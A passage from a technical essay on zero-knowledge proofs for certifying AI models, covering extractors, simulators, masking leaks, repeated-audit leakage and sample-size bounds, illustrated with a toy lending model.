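For a non-interactive proof, the extractor can rerun the developer's program and change the hash function's reply at the point where the challenge comes from. The cost of this step used to look alarming for protocols with many rounds. If a cheater makes Q hash queries and the protocol has μ rounds of challenges, the older general bound on the knowledge error is roughly Q^μ·κ. With κ = 2^−128, Q = 2^60 and ten rounds, it comes to 2^472, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Attema and colleagues prove that for a broad class of protocols it is at most

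(Q + 1)·κ,

however many rounds there are. In the same example, this is about 2^−68. Repeating a 1-in-97 check twenty times in sequence gains nothing from the theorem, because κ there is the chance of guessing the challenge in at least one round, and that chance grows with each repetition.

### Why the auditor cannot do the same

Even if an extractor can recover the lender's weights from a successful proof, it does not follow that an auditor can. The extractor has complete control of the prover and can return it to an earlier point any number of times. The auditor only exchanges messages with a company that runs the prover on its own machines.

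The auditor can ask for a second session, but the lender will draw a new mask. Suppose the first session uses the mask 50 and the challenge 10, so the answer is 80. The second uses the mask 71 and the challenge 20, so the answer is 71 + 60 = 131, or 34 modulo 97. If the auditor subtracts and divides as before, it gets (34 − 80)/10, which is 73 modulo 97. This number is unrelated to the weight, because the two masks differ and don't cancel. As Wikström observes, if a random collection of accepted transcripts were enough for extraction, an auditor could learn the witness by repeating the protocol a few times, and the protocol would not be zero-knowledge.

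The lender has to avoid accidentally rewinding its own proving machine. If its random number generator repeats a mask, or if it restores the machine from a backup mid-session and answers a new challenge, the auditor can find the weight with one subtraction and one division.

### Why only one model fits

Knowledge soundness shows that a successful lender holds some compliant model that matches com. Binding is also needed to show that it holds no other matching model. Suppose the lender commits to the model that denies everyone and still passes the audit. Running the extractor on the lender's program then produces compliant weights and a value of ρ that open com. But the lender already has a different opening of com, the one it used to make the commitment.

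Anyone with two openings can calculate k. On the toy curve, 53·G opens as 3 with ρ = 10 and as 8 with ρ = 9, so

3 + 10·k = 8 + 9·k,

and k = 5. On a real curve, a lender that passed in this way could therefore solve the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography assumes to be infeasible. As long as the assumption holds, the compliant model that the extractor finds must be the one the lender committed to.

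The same argument connects the audit to the proofs that accompany later decisions. These refer to the commitment from the audit, which the auditor may sign, as Luck and colleagues note. The relation for one decision is

com = Commit(w; ρ) and f(x) = y,

where the applicant's data x, the decision y and com are public, and w and ρ are secret. Take an applicant with x1 = 4 and x2 = 5. The certified model gives a score of 3·4 − 2·5 − 1 = 1 and approves. If the lender wants to deny this applicant, it has to prove the relation with y = 0. Some model behind com does deny the applicant, so plain soundness would not stop the lender. Knowledge soundness requires the lender to hold that model along with a ρ that fits com, and binding means that the only model it can open com to is the certified one.

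*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proposes proofs of this kind for AI services in general. Balan and colleagues point out that a provider can serve a model version that is cheaper to run than the one the customer paid for, and that customers may not notice the difference in quality. Anthropic adds that the developer may not be responsible, because a routing service between the developer and the user might substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might alter the text in transit.

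If a commitment covered only a language model's weights, the provider could still change the model's responses by adding other hidden instructions to the request or changing the rule for picking the next word. In Song's design, the commitment also fixes the number formats, the hidden prompts and this sampling rule. Each statement includes a number chosen by the client, which prevents the provider from reusing an old response and its proof.

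Song claims only that the provider proves possession of a computation that fits the commitment. The proof doesn't show which machine did the work, or that the provider did the work before it had the answer. A lender could in principle decide with another model and run the certified one afterwards, but it could prove only the decisions on which the two models agree, so applicants would be no worse off. A language-model provider wouldn't save money this way, because computing the required record afterwards takes at least as much work as running the model honestly.

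### Later versions, missing proofs and other models

The certificate covers one set of weights. If the lender retrains its model and the constant changes from −1 to −2, the new model needs a new commitment, and the old audit does not apply to it. The lender could prove that the new version came from the certified one by an agreed procedure. *zkLoRA* (2025) addresses such proofs for language models adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The lender would still have to prove compliance again for the new commitment, which it could not do with the constant at −2.

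The lender might also send some decisions without a proof. If it proves 90% of its decisions, the accepted proofs contain no information about the other 10%, and the lender can choose which decisions those are. A regulator can treat any denial without a valid proof as invalid, but it will learn that a proof is missing only if somebody checks. George and colleagues face a similar gap in shared training. Their aggregator, the server that combines the hospitals' contributions, proves that it processed every recorded contribution correctly, but not that it recorded every contribution it received. They suggest a public log that participants can add to but not edit. For lending, such a log could list applications without revealing the applicants' identities, and an auditor could count how many lack a proof.

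A lender may also run a model it has never committed to. It could use an uncertified program to turn away everyone from one district before their applications reach the certified model. Every decision by the certified model would still come with a valid proof. Binding does not limit how many models the lender owns. To close this gap, the rule has to cover the whole path from application to decision, and applicants need some way to show that they applied.

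### False data behind a valid commitment

Proofs of training also do not guarantee that the training data are genuine. In the protocol by Melissaris and colleagues, a developer with a valid proof must know the committed dataset, but the relation does not require its records to be true. If the lender invents 500 borrowers who repaid their loans and commits to them along with its real records, the extractor will recover the invented borrowers too. Luck and colleagues show that a developer can exploit this by forging its training data and then following the approved training procedure exactly. George and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own framework, and note that the law treats whether data are genuine and representative as a matter of data governance.

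Digital signatures can help. Suppose a credit bureau signs each borrower's record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the bureau's public key, but nobody else can feasibly produce a signature for a new record. The relation can then include an additional test for every record d in the training data:

Verify(bureau's public key, d, signature on d) = 1.

The public key is part of the statement, while the records and signatures are part of the witness, which the auditor does not see. A lender that invents 500 borrowers no longer has a valid witness unless the bureau cooperates or loses control of its signing key.

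However, a signature matches only the exact data that was signed, and developers rarely train on data in its original form. Balan and colleagues discuss C2PA, an industry standard that lets cameras sign their photographs. Cropping or resizing a photograph changes the file, so the camera's signature no longer matches. Editing software can sign the new version, but the auditor then has to trust that software, and an attacker who takes it over could sign any image. A lender that converts incomes from dollars into small whole numbers has the same problem. It can still use the bureau's signature if it also proves the conversion, by adding the original records and the conversion formula to the relation.

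A lender can also mislead the auditor by leaving records out. If the bureau supplies 1,000 signed records and the lender drops 200 borrowers who defaulted, the signatures on the other 800 remain valid. The bureau could prevent this by signing a commitment to the complete list, provided that the relation being proved requires the lender to train on all of it. George and colleagues suggest that each participant register a commitment to its dataset when it joins, so that all later proofs refer to the same data. A hospital then cannot choose different records to suit each new rule, although it could still register bad ones at the start.

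*ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model to an authorised dataset using signed information about that dataset. It is intended for sectors such as healthcare that restrict which data a developer may use. It avoids proving every training step, which would take a great deal of computation for a large model. As a result, the auditor doesn't get a step-by-step check that training on this data produces exactly the committed weights.

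Even with a signature on every record and a proof of every training step, the auditor depends on the people who collected the data. If the bureau lists a default that never happened, its signature on that record is still valid, and the lender can train on the false record and prove that it carried out every training step correctly.

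## How zero-knowledge protects weights and training data, and what it leaves exposed

A proof is zero-knowledge if the auditor could have produced everything it sees without knowing the secret. Cryptographers show this by constructing a simulator, an efficient algorithm that receives the statement but not the witness (the secret) and outputs transcripts that look like real ones. A real transcript therefore doesn't help an auditor learn the weights, because the auditor could have run the simulator and obtained something just as informative.

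### A transcript that fits every weight

The masked exchange about the weight 3 is short enough to simulate by hand. The auditor sees the commitment 53·G, the first message 70·G, its own challenge of 10, and the answers f = 80 and s = 7. The lender got 80 by adding ten times its weight to its mask of 50. A lender with the weight 5 and the mask 30 would also have answered 80, and everything else the auditor sees could have been the same too:

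| Weight | ρ | Mask | Mask's random number | com_w | com_m | f | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 50 | 4 | 53·G | 70·G | 80 | 7 |
| 5 | 29 | 30 | 8 | 53·G | 70·G | 80 | 7 |
| 0 | 30 | 80 | 95 | 53·G | 70·G | 80 | 7 |

Each of the 97 possible weights has exactly one row like these. The lender draws all its random numbers uniformly from 0 to 96, so the transcript gives the auditor no reason to prefer one weight to another.

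The simulator doesn't know any of these rows. It picks the challenge first, say 10, and then picks f and s at random, say 25 and 60. From these it works backwards to the first message that makes the auditor's check succeed:

Commit(25; 60) − 10·com_w = 34·G − 45·G = 86·G.

The resulting transcript passes, although nobody used the weight to make it. In a real session, f and s are also uniformly random, because the mask and its random number are. The first message follows from f and s in the same way, so real and simulated transcripts have exactly the same distribution.

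### Why a cheating lender cannot use the simulator

The simulator can produce accepted transcripts without the weight because it has the challenge before it computes the first message. A dishonest lender has to send the first message before the auditor draws the challenge, so it has only its usual 1-in-97 chance of guessing the challenge.

In a non-interactive proof the challenge comes from a hash, so the simulator needs a different advantage. *VeilFL* (2026), a protocol for tracing misbehaving participants in anonymous shared training, contains a typical example. Its simulator picks the challenge and the answer at random, calculates the first message from the verifier's equations, and then sets the hash of that message to the challenge it picked. This works only in the random-oracle model, where the simulator can choose the hash function's outputs, while a real lender has to accept whatever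 the function returns. The simulation fails if someone has already asked for the hash of that message, which happens with negligible probability.

Systems with a trusted setup allow a third method, in which the simulator generates the public parameters itself and keeps the secret numbers used to create them. In a real setup, the participants delete these numbers, so no one should have them.

### Perfect, statistical and computational zero-knowledge

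To compare real and simulated transcripts, cryptographers imagine a distinguisher D, an algorithm that reads a transcript and outputs 1 if it thinks the transcript is real. Its advantage is

| Pr[D outputs 1 on a real transcript] − Pr[D outputs 1 on a simulated one] |.

A protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge if the advantage is zero for every D, as in the exchange above. It is statistically zero-knowledge if the advantage is negligible for every D, even one with unlimited computing power. It is computationally zero-knowledge if the advantage is negligible for every D that is feasible to run.

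Suppose the lender's random number generator never produces 0 as a mask. With a challenge of 10 and an answer of 80, a mask of 0 would mean a weight of 8, so the auditor can rule out 8. Each session rules out one wrong weight, and after about 500 sessions, on average, only the true weight, 3, remains. On a real curve the same fault would rule out one weight in about 2^256, so the protocol would still be statistically zero-knowledge. If the lender instead commits by hashing its weights with ρ, the secrecy is usually only computational, because an auditor with unlimited computing power could search all possible inputs.

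The simulator in the example also assumes that the auditor draws its challenge at random. A malicious auditor might instead compute the challenge from the lender's first message, and the simulator could not know it in advance. In the toy version, the simulator can guess the challenge and start again whenever it is wrong, which takes 97 attempts on average. With 2^256 possible challenges, guessing is infeasible. The auditor may still be unable to learn the weight, but the simulator no longer shows this.

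Papers on compliance proofs, including *zkLLMPoT* and the one by Luck and colleagues, often make the weaker assumption that the auditor follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the transcript. Luck and colleagues point out that their protocol also withstands malicious auditors if the underlying proof system does. Non-interactive systems can, because the auditor sends no challenge that it could manipulate.

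### Masks in a full proof

A full proof contains many revealed values, and each needs its own protection. Many systems turn a list of secrets into a polynomial and then let the auditor see the polynomial's value at a random point. For the lender's three weights, the polynomial could be

A(X) = 3 − 8X + 3X²,

which equals 3, −2 and −1 at X = 0, 1 and 2. If the auditor asks for the value at 5, it gets 38, which is one equation in three unknown weights. Two more proofs that use other points would give it the whole model. The same thing happens more slowly with large models. *Sable*, which has no masks and is therefore meant for models with public weights, would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, according to its designers' estimate.

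To prevent this, the lender picks a random number b and uses

A(X) + b·X·(X − 1)·(X − 2).

The added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2, so the polynomial still contains the weights. At X = 5 the term is 60·b, and as b runs from 0 to 96 the total takes every value modulo 97 exactly once. With b = 7, for example, the auditor sees 70 instead of 38. But one random number protects only one value. If the auditor also saw the polynomial's value at 6, it could eliminate b from the two equations and again have an equation about the weights.

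Designers have to count every value that a proof discloses. *zkComposer* (2026) splits a neural network into parts and proves each part separately, so the values on the boundary between two parts appear in at least two proofs. If the network also feeds a layer's result directly into a later part, three or more proofs may use that result. The prover has to choose enough random numbers to cover all these proofs together.

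*Artemis* (2024) describes two ways of adding the random numbers. PLONK, a widely used zk-SNARK, adds a term like the one above. This lengthens the polynomial slightly, and because the software works with lengths that are powers of two, a list of exactly 1,024 values would need 2,048 places. Halo2, the system ZKAudit uses, puts random values into unused places at the end of the list, which avoids the extra length if enough places are free.

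A commitment to the weights needs special care because the developer reuses it for years. *Sable* reports that the hiding commitment in Anthropic's FlashProve can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the developer needs a new commitment and a way to show that it contains the same model. Song avoids the limit by checking the committed weights inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor never sees the opened values. But the faster of Song's two provers still lacks a simulator, so its secrecy has not yet been proved in the usual way.

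PLONK's designers argued informally that it was zero-knowledge but never constructed a simulator. Sefranek, in *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*, tried to construct one and found that the original specification left out some masks. To save space, the prover split one long polynomial into three pieces and committed to each without masking it separately. Sefranek describes an attack that reveals which of two known witnesses the prover used. In the lender's case, an auditor with two candidate models in mind could find out which one was behind the proof. The attack concerns a definition of zero-knowledge that allows unlimited computing power, so it may not have been feasible in practice.

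The repair adds a random number at the end of one piece and subtracts it at the start of the next, so it cancels when the verifier combines the pieces. Sefranek constructs a simulator and proves that the repaired version is statistically zero-knowledge. The missing masks affected neither completeness nor soundness, so ordinary tests that honest proofs pass and forged ones fail could not have revealed the problem.

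### Hashes that let anyone test a guess

Masks inside the proof don't protect a secret if the developer also publishes an unprotected hash of it. If the lender published a hash of its weights without ρ, anyone could hash candidate weights and compare the results. Trying every possible set of weights is impossible for a model with billions of them, but the list of plausible candidates may be short. A competitor could hash every openly available model to find out whether a company's secret model is one of them.

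Training records are easier to guess than weights. Suppose the lender publishes a plain hash of each past borrower's record, and a neighbour knows everything in one record except the borrower's income, recorded in thousands of dollars up to 200, and whether they repaid. The neighbour can hash all of the roughly 400 possibilities in less than a second, and a match reveals that the person borrowed from this lender, what they earned and whether they defaulted. Plain hashes also show which records are identical.

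ZKAudit publishes a separate commitment to each training example. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues assume that these commitments are hiding, and suggest that in practice a developer can publish hashes of the data and weights. They add a random string to the hash of the weights to stop people from testing guesses, but do not mention one for the training examples. In their secrecy argument, they also treat the weight hash as the only public information from the training stage, although the protocol publishes the example hashes too. A developer who followed the text literally would let anybody with a copy of a photograph check whether the training set contains exactly that file. Developers can easily fix this by adding a fresh random string to each example's hash and keeping the strings as part of the witness.

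*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving that a bank's fair-lending figures meet agreed limits, specifies a hiding commitment to the weights but does not yet implement it. The current software builds the weights into the circuit, and only the verification key, which the examiner receives, ties a proof to them. The paper treats this as a weakness in binding, but it could also weaken secrecy. In PLONK as Sefranek describes it, anyone can calculate the verification key from the circuit without using random numbers. If the bank's software works the same way, an examiner with a few candidate models could compile each one and compare its key with the bank's.

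### What the verdict and the statement disclose

Zero-knowledge never protects anything in the statement being proved, because the simulator receives that statement as input. Even learning only that the statement is true narrows down the secret weights. The lender's circuit allows each of the three weights to be a whole number from −8 to 7, which makes 4,096 possible models, and 1,407 of them make at most one error on the audit set. An auditor who accepts the proof can therefore rule out the other 2,689. If the lender had also reported the exact number of errors, the auditor would have been left with 1,350 candidates for one error or 57 for none.

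Under George and colleagues' definition of policy-relative privacy, no feasible algorithm can tell apart the transcripts produced by any two secret inputs that satisfy the same policy and lead to the same public information. The auditor therefore can't distinguish among the 1,407 compliant models. But because the definition compares pairs, it gives no guarantee if a rule is so strict that only one secret input satisfies it, whereas zero-knowledge requires a simulator that works even in that case.

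Statements in real systems contain much more than a limit on errors. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture. In *zkLLMPoT* the architecture, the test sequences and the resulting score are public. A company may regard its architecture as a trade secret, and the exact score can also be commercially sensitive. The auditor often needs to know only that the score lies in an acceptable range, so the relation can check the range and keep the score itself in the witness.

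The most useful description of a system's secrecy is therefore a list of the simulator's inputs. For a language-model service, Song lists the request and the visible response, the usage figures the customer already receives (including the number of hidden reasoning tokens), the commitment and the dates it changes, upper limits on the model's size, the rules for refusing requests, and a public record of outages. The model's depth and width, number formats, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning are supposed to stay secret, though the current version still reveals the rough dimensions of some models.

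### Failed proofs, timing and size

Refusal rules and outages are on Song's list because a missing proof can also reveal information. Suppose the lender attaches a proof to each decision using its usual circuit, in which scores must lie between −32 and 31. An applicant with x1 = 10 and x2 = 0 scores 29 and receives an approval with a proof. Another, with x1 = 11 and x2 = 0, scores 32, which is outside that range, so the lender cannot produce a proof. Since all weights lie between −8 and 7, the approval and the missing proof together show that the first weight is 3, even though neither the proof system nor the masks are flawed.

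The lender could avoid this by announcing in advance which inputs it accepts and choosing a circuit that works for all of them. This is harder for language models, because a provider that proves a whole-number copy of its model may be unable to prove the floating-point model's response, depending on hidden values. Song shows that any rate of such refusals above zero lets a customer who sends enough queries tell two models apart. That is one reason Song's design checks the original floating-point calculation, with a target of at most one failed proof in about a million honest responses.

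Proving time can also leak information. If the lender's software skipped multiplications by zero, a quick proof would suggest that many weights are zero. A constant proof size does not guarantee a constant proving time. In the ZKAudit experiments, every proof of an image classifier's training step was 9.03 kilobytes, but proving time varied about sevenfold with the numerical precision, which was not secret. To prevent such leaks, a developer can release proofs on a fixed schedule and always do the same amount of work.

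Providers can save money by proving several requests together, but combining different customers' requests can also reveal their prompts to each other. In *Sable*, whoever checks a batch needs all the prompts and responses in it.

### What the model's outputs give away

Every use of a model reveals information about it, even with a compliance proof. The lender approves everyone for whom 3·x1 − 2·x2 is at least 1. A competitor who collects enough decisions can copy this boundary without learning whether the weights are 3, −2 and −1 or 6, −4 and −2, which give the same decisions. If a valid proof accompanies every decision, the copy may even be better, because the competitor knows that each example came from the real model.

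Outputs can also reveal who was in the training data. Models often fit their training examples more closely than similar examples they were not trained on. An auditor can measure this with the loss, a number that is low when the model predicts a text well. An unusually low loss on one patient's letter suggests that the developer trained on that letter. *zkLLMPoT* lists such a membership check among the audits it supports. The auditor submits a text, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on it. A regulator might use this check to look for data that a company should not have used, but a curious auditor could run it on any patient's letter. The simulator would receive the loss as part of the statement, so even a perfectly zero-knowledge proof would not hide what the loss reveals about the patient.

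Differential privacy is the usual protection against this. It is a property of the training procedure rather than of the proof. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that would occur 10% of the time without a borrower's record can occur at most about 11.1% of the time with it. Someone who studies the finished model can therefore learn very little about whether that borrower was in the data. To achieve this, developers limit each record's influence on training and add random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a developer took both steps throughout training.

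Zero-knowledge and differential privacy can't replace each other. Zero-knowledge hides the weights and the records from anyone who reads the proof, without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't limit what the model discloses in use. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person, even if the developer publishes all the weights. It doesn't keep the weights secret or protect facts about the borrowers as a group, such as their average income. A lender that wants to protect both its model and its past borrowers needs both, along with limits on how many questions outsiders can ask.

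### Adding up the answers from repeated audits

Zero-knowledge applies to each proof separately, so an auditor can combine the answers from several proofs to work out a number the lender wants to keep secret. Suppose the lender's model makes 137 errors on an audit set of 1,000 applicants. The auditor first asks for a proof that the model makes at most 500 errors, then chooses each new limit according to the last answer, narrowing the range until only 137 is left.

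| Question | Limit on errors | Can the lender prove it? | Errors still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | yes | 0–500 |
| 2 | 250 | yes | 0–250 |
| 3 | 125 | no | 126–250 |
| 4 | 188 | yes | 126–188 |
| 5 | 157 | yes | 126–157 |
| 6 | 141 | yes | 126–141 |
| 7 | 133 | no | 134–141 |
| 8 | 137 | yes | 134–137 |
| 9 | 135 | no | 136–137 |
| 10 | 136 | no | 137 |

After ten questions, the auditor knows that the model's accuracy is exactly 86.3%, assuming that the lender proves every limit it can. The auditor could then learn about individuals by removing one applicant and asking whether the model makes at most 136 errors on the other 999. A "yes" would mean that the model was wrong about the removed applicant. Asking one such question per person would reveal every decision on the audit set, which the original proof kept secret.

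At most, k yes-or-no answers can separate 2^k possibilities. Twelve well-chosen questions could in principle identify one of the lender's 4,096 possible models. A model with a billion eight-bit weights has 2^8,000,000,000 possibilities, so nobody will reconstruct it from a few hundred audits. Repeated audits are more likely to expose particular facts, such as an exact score or how the model treats one person.

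The developer can limit this by agreeing on the questions before the audit starts. In *ZK-SR117*, the bank and its supervisor fix a list of numerical limits, one for each figure. This would prevent a search like the one in the table, as long as they don't keep revising the list. Different auditors could still pool their answers, so the lender should keep a record of what it has proved about each model, to whom, and on which data. Adding noise to the reported figures, as differential privacy does, would blur the effect of a single applicant, but it could make a lender that barely complies fail by chance.

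### How long each property has to last

A proof has to be sound when the auditor relies on it, and a forgery method discovered later doesn't undermine a proof the auditor has already dated. The commitment has to stay binding somewhat longer, because the lender uses it for new decisions while the certificate is in force.

Secrecy has to last as long as anyone keeps the transcript and the secret still matters, because a developer can't recall a published proof. Song requires zero-knowledge to hold against anyone who obtains a proof, since customers may pass theirs on. Weights may lose their commercial value within a few years, but a medical record or a loan default can remain sensitive for the rest of a person's life. Scaramuzza and colleagues assume a lifetime of five to ten years for their credit proofs, but that figure concerns soundness. Whether the applicants' data stay secret afterwards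 depends on how the system hides the data.

Pedersen commitments suit this pattern well. A quantum computer could break their binding, which would endanger certificates still in use. However, old commitments would reveal no more about the weights than they do today. Perfect and statistical zero-knowledge last equally well because, unlike computational zero-knowledge, they do not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power.

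Secrecy that is perfect in theory is usually only computational in practice, because the definitions assume truly random masks, while most software uses a generator to stretch a short random seed into as many numbers as it needs. Someone who later broke the generator, or found an old copy of the seed, could recalculate the masks and subtract them from the answers. The lender has to keep ρ to make further proofs, but it can delete the seeds and masks as soon as a proof is finished.

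## Proving a property of the population from an audit sample

A regulator cares how the lender's model will treat people who have not applied yet, but the lender's proof covers only the four applicants in the audit set. If the circuit is flawless and the soundness error is 2^−100, the auditor can be practically certain that the committed model makes at most one error on A, B, C and D, but it still knows nothing about how the model would treat a fifth applicant. Luck and colleagues found that a developer who knew the audit set in advance could certify a model at over 99% accuracy even though it scored below 30% on new data from the same distribution. Such a proof is valid because the model does score that high on the audit set.

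### Measured error and true error

Let the population be everyone whom the model might have to judge, such as all loan applicants in a country over a year. The model then has two error rates:

measured error = errors on the audit set / n

true error = Pr[the model errs on a person drawn at random from the population].

A circuit can calculate the measured error exactly but not the true error, because nobody has the data for the whole population. The auditor has to infer the true error from the measured one, and four applicants are far too few for that. Even if the regulator drew them at random after the lender had fixed its model, a model with a true error of 50% would make at most one mistake 31% of the time. A model with a true error of 25%, which just meets the rule, would make two or more mistakes 26% of the time.

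### Four definitions for a claim about the population

Luck and colleagues know of no earlier work on certifying models that defined security for claims about a population, so they restate completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge for such claims.

Completeness now allows a false-rejection rate of up to p, so for every model that has the required property in the population, the auditor must accept with probability at least 1 − p. An unlucky audit sample can make an honest lender fail even if the underlying proof system is perfectly complete. Binding keeps its usual meaning and covers both the model and the training data.

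Zero-knowledge means that an honest run reveals nothing about the model except that it has the property in the population. This guarantee depends on the false-rejection rate, because the simulator always produces a successful audit, while a compliant lender occasionally fails a real one. When that happens, the auditor learns that the measured error was above the limit. Luck and colleagues therefore require a negligible false-rejection rate. If the rate is small but not negligible, they suggest a weaker definition that allows a correspondingly small leak.

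Soundness can't be exact either, because a model just above the limit passes a random test almost as often as one just below it. Relaxed knowledge soundness deals with this by adding a second, looser limit. Whatever strategy the developer follows, an extractor must recover a model that matches com and meets the looser limit, with

Pr[extractor succeeds] ≥ Pr[auditor accepts] − κ − q.

Here κ is the proof system's knowledge error, and q is the false-acceptance rate, which is the highest probability that a model violating even the looser limit passes the test.

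### Commit, sample, prove

The protocol that meets these definitions changes the order of the audit. The lender first commits to its model and sends com. The auditor draws n people at random from the population only after receiving com, then sends their data with the correct decisions. Finally, the lender proves in zero knowledge that the model in com passes the test on these people.

If the model is fixed before the auditor draws the sample, each person in the sample is like a toss of the same biased coin, which lands on "error" with probability equal to the model's true error. In a large sample, the measured error is therefore very likely to be close to the true error. This reasoning fails if the lender sees the sample before fixing the model, because the lender can then search for a model that does well on those particular people. A lender that knows the original four applicants can submit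 any of the 1,407 models that pass on them, however badly that model treats everyone else.

A larger sample could in principle make up for the wrong order, but the auditor would have to allow for every model the lender might have chosen. At the precision used below, each doubling of the number of possible models adds about 870 people to the required sample, so a model with a billion eight-bit weights would require about seven trillion people. If the lender commits first, 10,000 people are enough for a model of any size.

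A Pedersen commitment is consistent with every possible model, so the security proof cannot rely on the commitment alone to identify the lender's model. Luck and colleagues have their extractor recover a model from one run of the lender's program, then run the program again with a newly drawn sample. If a different model comes out, the lender can open com to two different models, which the binding property rules out. If the same model comes out, it cannot have depended on the second sample, so a bad model passes that sample only at the test's false-acceptance rate. The argument works for any proof system and commitment scheme with the standard properties, and for any test whose two error rates the designer can bound.

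### Sample sizes for an accuracy rule

For accuracy, the designer picks a limit t on the true error and a margin δ. With 10,000 people, a limit of 25% and a margin of two percentage points, the protocol uses these thresholds:

| | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the true error | t | 25% |
| Highest measured error that passes | t + δ | 27%, or 2,700 errors |
| True error guaranteed after acceptance | t + 2δ | 29% |

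Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, says that the measured error differs from the true error by δ or more with probability at most

2·exp(−2nδ²).

A model with a true error of at most t fails only if its measured error is more than δ too high. A model with a true error above t + 2δ passes only if its measured error is more than δ too low. The same bound therefore limits the probability of both false rejection and false acceptance.

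| People in the sample | δ | Bound on each error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| 87,500 | 0.02 | about 2^−100 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many people. The bound has to hold for every possible true error, so it is often pessimistic. A lender at exactly 25% would fail the test with 10,000 people only about twice in a million audits.

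The audit guarantees neither a pass nor a fail for models with a true error between 25% and 29%, and a model at 27% passes about half the time. The regulator decides who bears this uncertainty. If it needs assurance that no accepted model has a true error above 25%, it can set t at 21% and accept at most 2,300 errors, but then only lenders whose models have a true error of 21% or less can count on passing.

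The auditor's total risk of a false acceptance is roughly the sum of the sampling error and the cryptographic error. Here the sampling error is 0.0007 and the cryptographic error is 2^−100, so a stronger proof system would not make the audit noticeably more reliable. Reducing the sampling error to 2^−100 would take a sample of about 87,500 people at the same margin, which is seldom worth the expense. An error of 1 in 1,500 would make a non-interactive proof useless, because a cheater can make billions of attempts in private, but in an audit the lender gets only one draw and the auditor sees the result.

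Fairness rules need more data. For demographic parity, Luck and colleagues accept a measured gap of up to t + 2δ and guarantee a true gap of at most t + 4δ, with both error rates at most

4·exp(−2mδ²),

where m is the number of people in the smaller group. If that group makes up a tenth of a sample of 10,000, m is 1,000 and the formula gives 1.8 at δ = 0.02, which is no guarantee at all. The auditor would need about 10,900 people from each group to get the bound down to 0.0007, and could then still accept a true gap eight percentage points above the limit.

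### Repeated attempts and reused audit sets

A lender that fails an audit can adjust its model, commit again and ask for another audit. If every attempt gets a fresh sample, k attempts raise the bound on false acceptance by a factor of at most k, so 100 attempts raise it from 0.0007 to about 0.07. Adding about 5,800 people to each sample would bring the bound for all 100 attempts together back to 0.0007, but the auditor can make this correction only if it knows how many attempts there will be.

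In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having people choose between two anonymous responses. With no limit on attempts, some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Simulations and live experiments confirmed that picking the best of several versions inflates the ranking. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. A regulator could similarly keep a public log of every commitment submitted for audit, including those that failed. Chatbot Arena also could not guarantee that customers received the version it had ranked, a problem that commitments solve.

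The auditor should draw the sample with its own randomness. If the two sides instead used a hash of com to select people from a large pool, the lender could keep changing ρ and recomputing the hash until it got a favourable sample. At a false-acceptance rate of 0.0007, that would take about 1,500 private attempts on average.

Reusing an audit set is worse than repeating an audit with fresh data. The lender needs the applicants' data to make its proof, so after the first audit it knows the whole set. It would make any later commitment after seeing the sample, so the bound would no longer apply.

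Even if an auditor hides the data and announces only whether each model passed, the results reveal something about the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) calculate the size of this effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and the developer's next model may depend on which one occurred, so the probability of a misleading result can grow by a factor of up to 2^k. With ten answers, a bound of 0.0007 on that probability rises to 0.69.

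Dwork and colleagues also designed a test set that can be reused much more. Their algorithm compares a model's average result on the training data with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns an average with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the models do not overfit too often. Using this algorithm in a confidential audit would require running a secret model on secret data. Luck and colleagues suggest secure multiparty computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other, but this adds to the computation required.

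Public benchmarks are the extreme case of reuse, because the developer may have had the questions before it trained the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models before any fine-tuning, by letting them continue writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions that were not in its input, along with their reference answers. These included 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of the questions anyway. A compliance proof on HumanEval would still be weak evidence of performance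 on new programming tasks, even if the developer published its commitment before the audit.

### How nine published protocols fare

Luck and colleagues checked nine published protocols for this weakness, mainly by asking whether the developer must commit before it sees the audit data. Six are at least partly vulnerable.

Three of the six prove accuracy with sound cryptography, but their descriptions do not specify when the auditor reveals the test data, and suggest using public datasets. These three are the easiest to repair, because an auditor can use the same proof systems in the commit-sample-prove order. Confidential-PROFITT, which certifies the fairness of decision trees, relies on the developer to commit to its real training data. In P2NIA, another fairness audit, the developer supplies the audit data itself. Confidential-DPproof, the sixth, certifies private training and is harder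 to repair.

The other three avoid the weakness in different ways. In a protocol by Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to its model before the client reveals the test set. The developer and the client each pay a deposit, and the developer loses its deposit if it cannot prove the accuracy it claimed, which also makes repeated attempts expensive. FairProof gives each client a certificate about that client's own case, and OATH checks fairness on the queries that clients send. But all three certify only particular cases, and none includes a calculation, like the one for accuracy above, that extends the result to the population.

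### Proofs of private training

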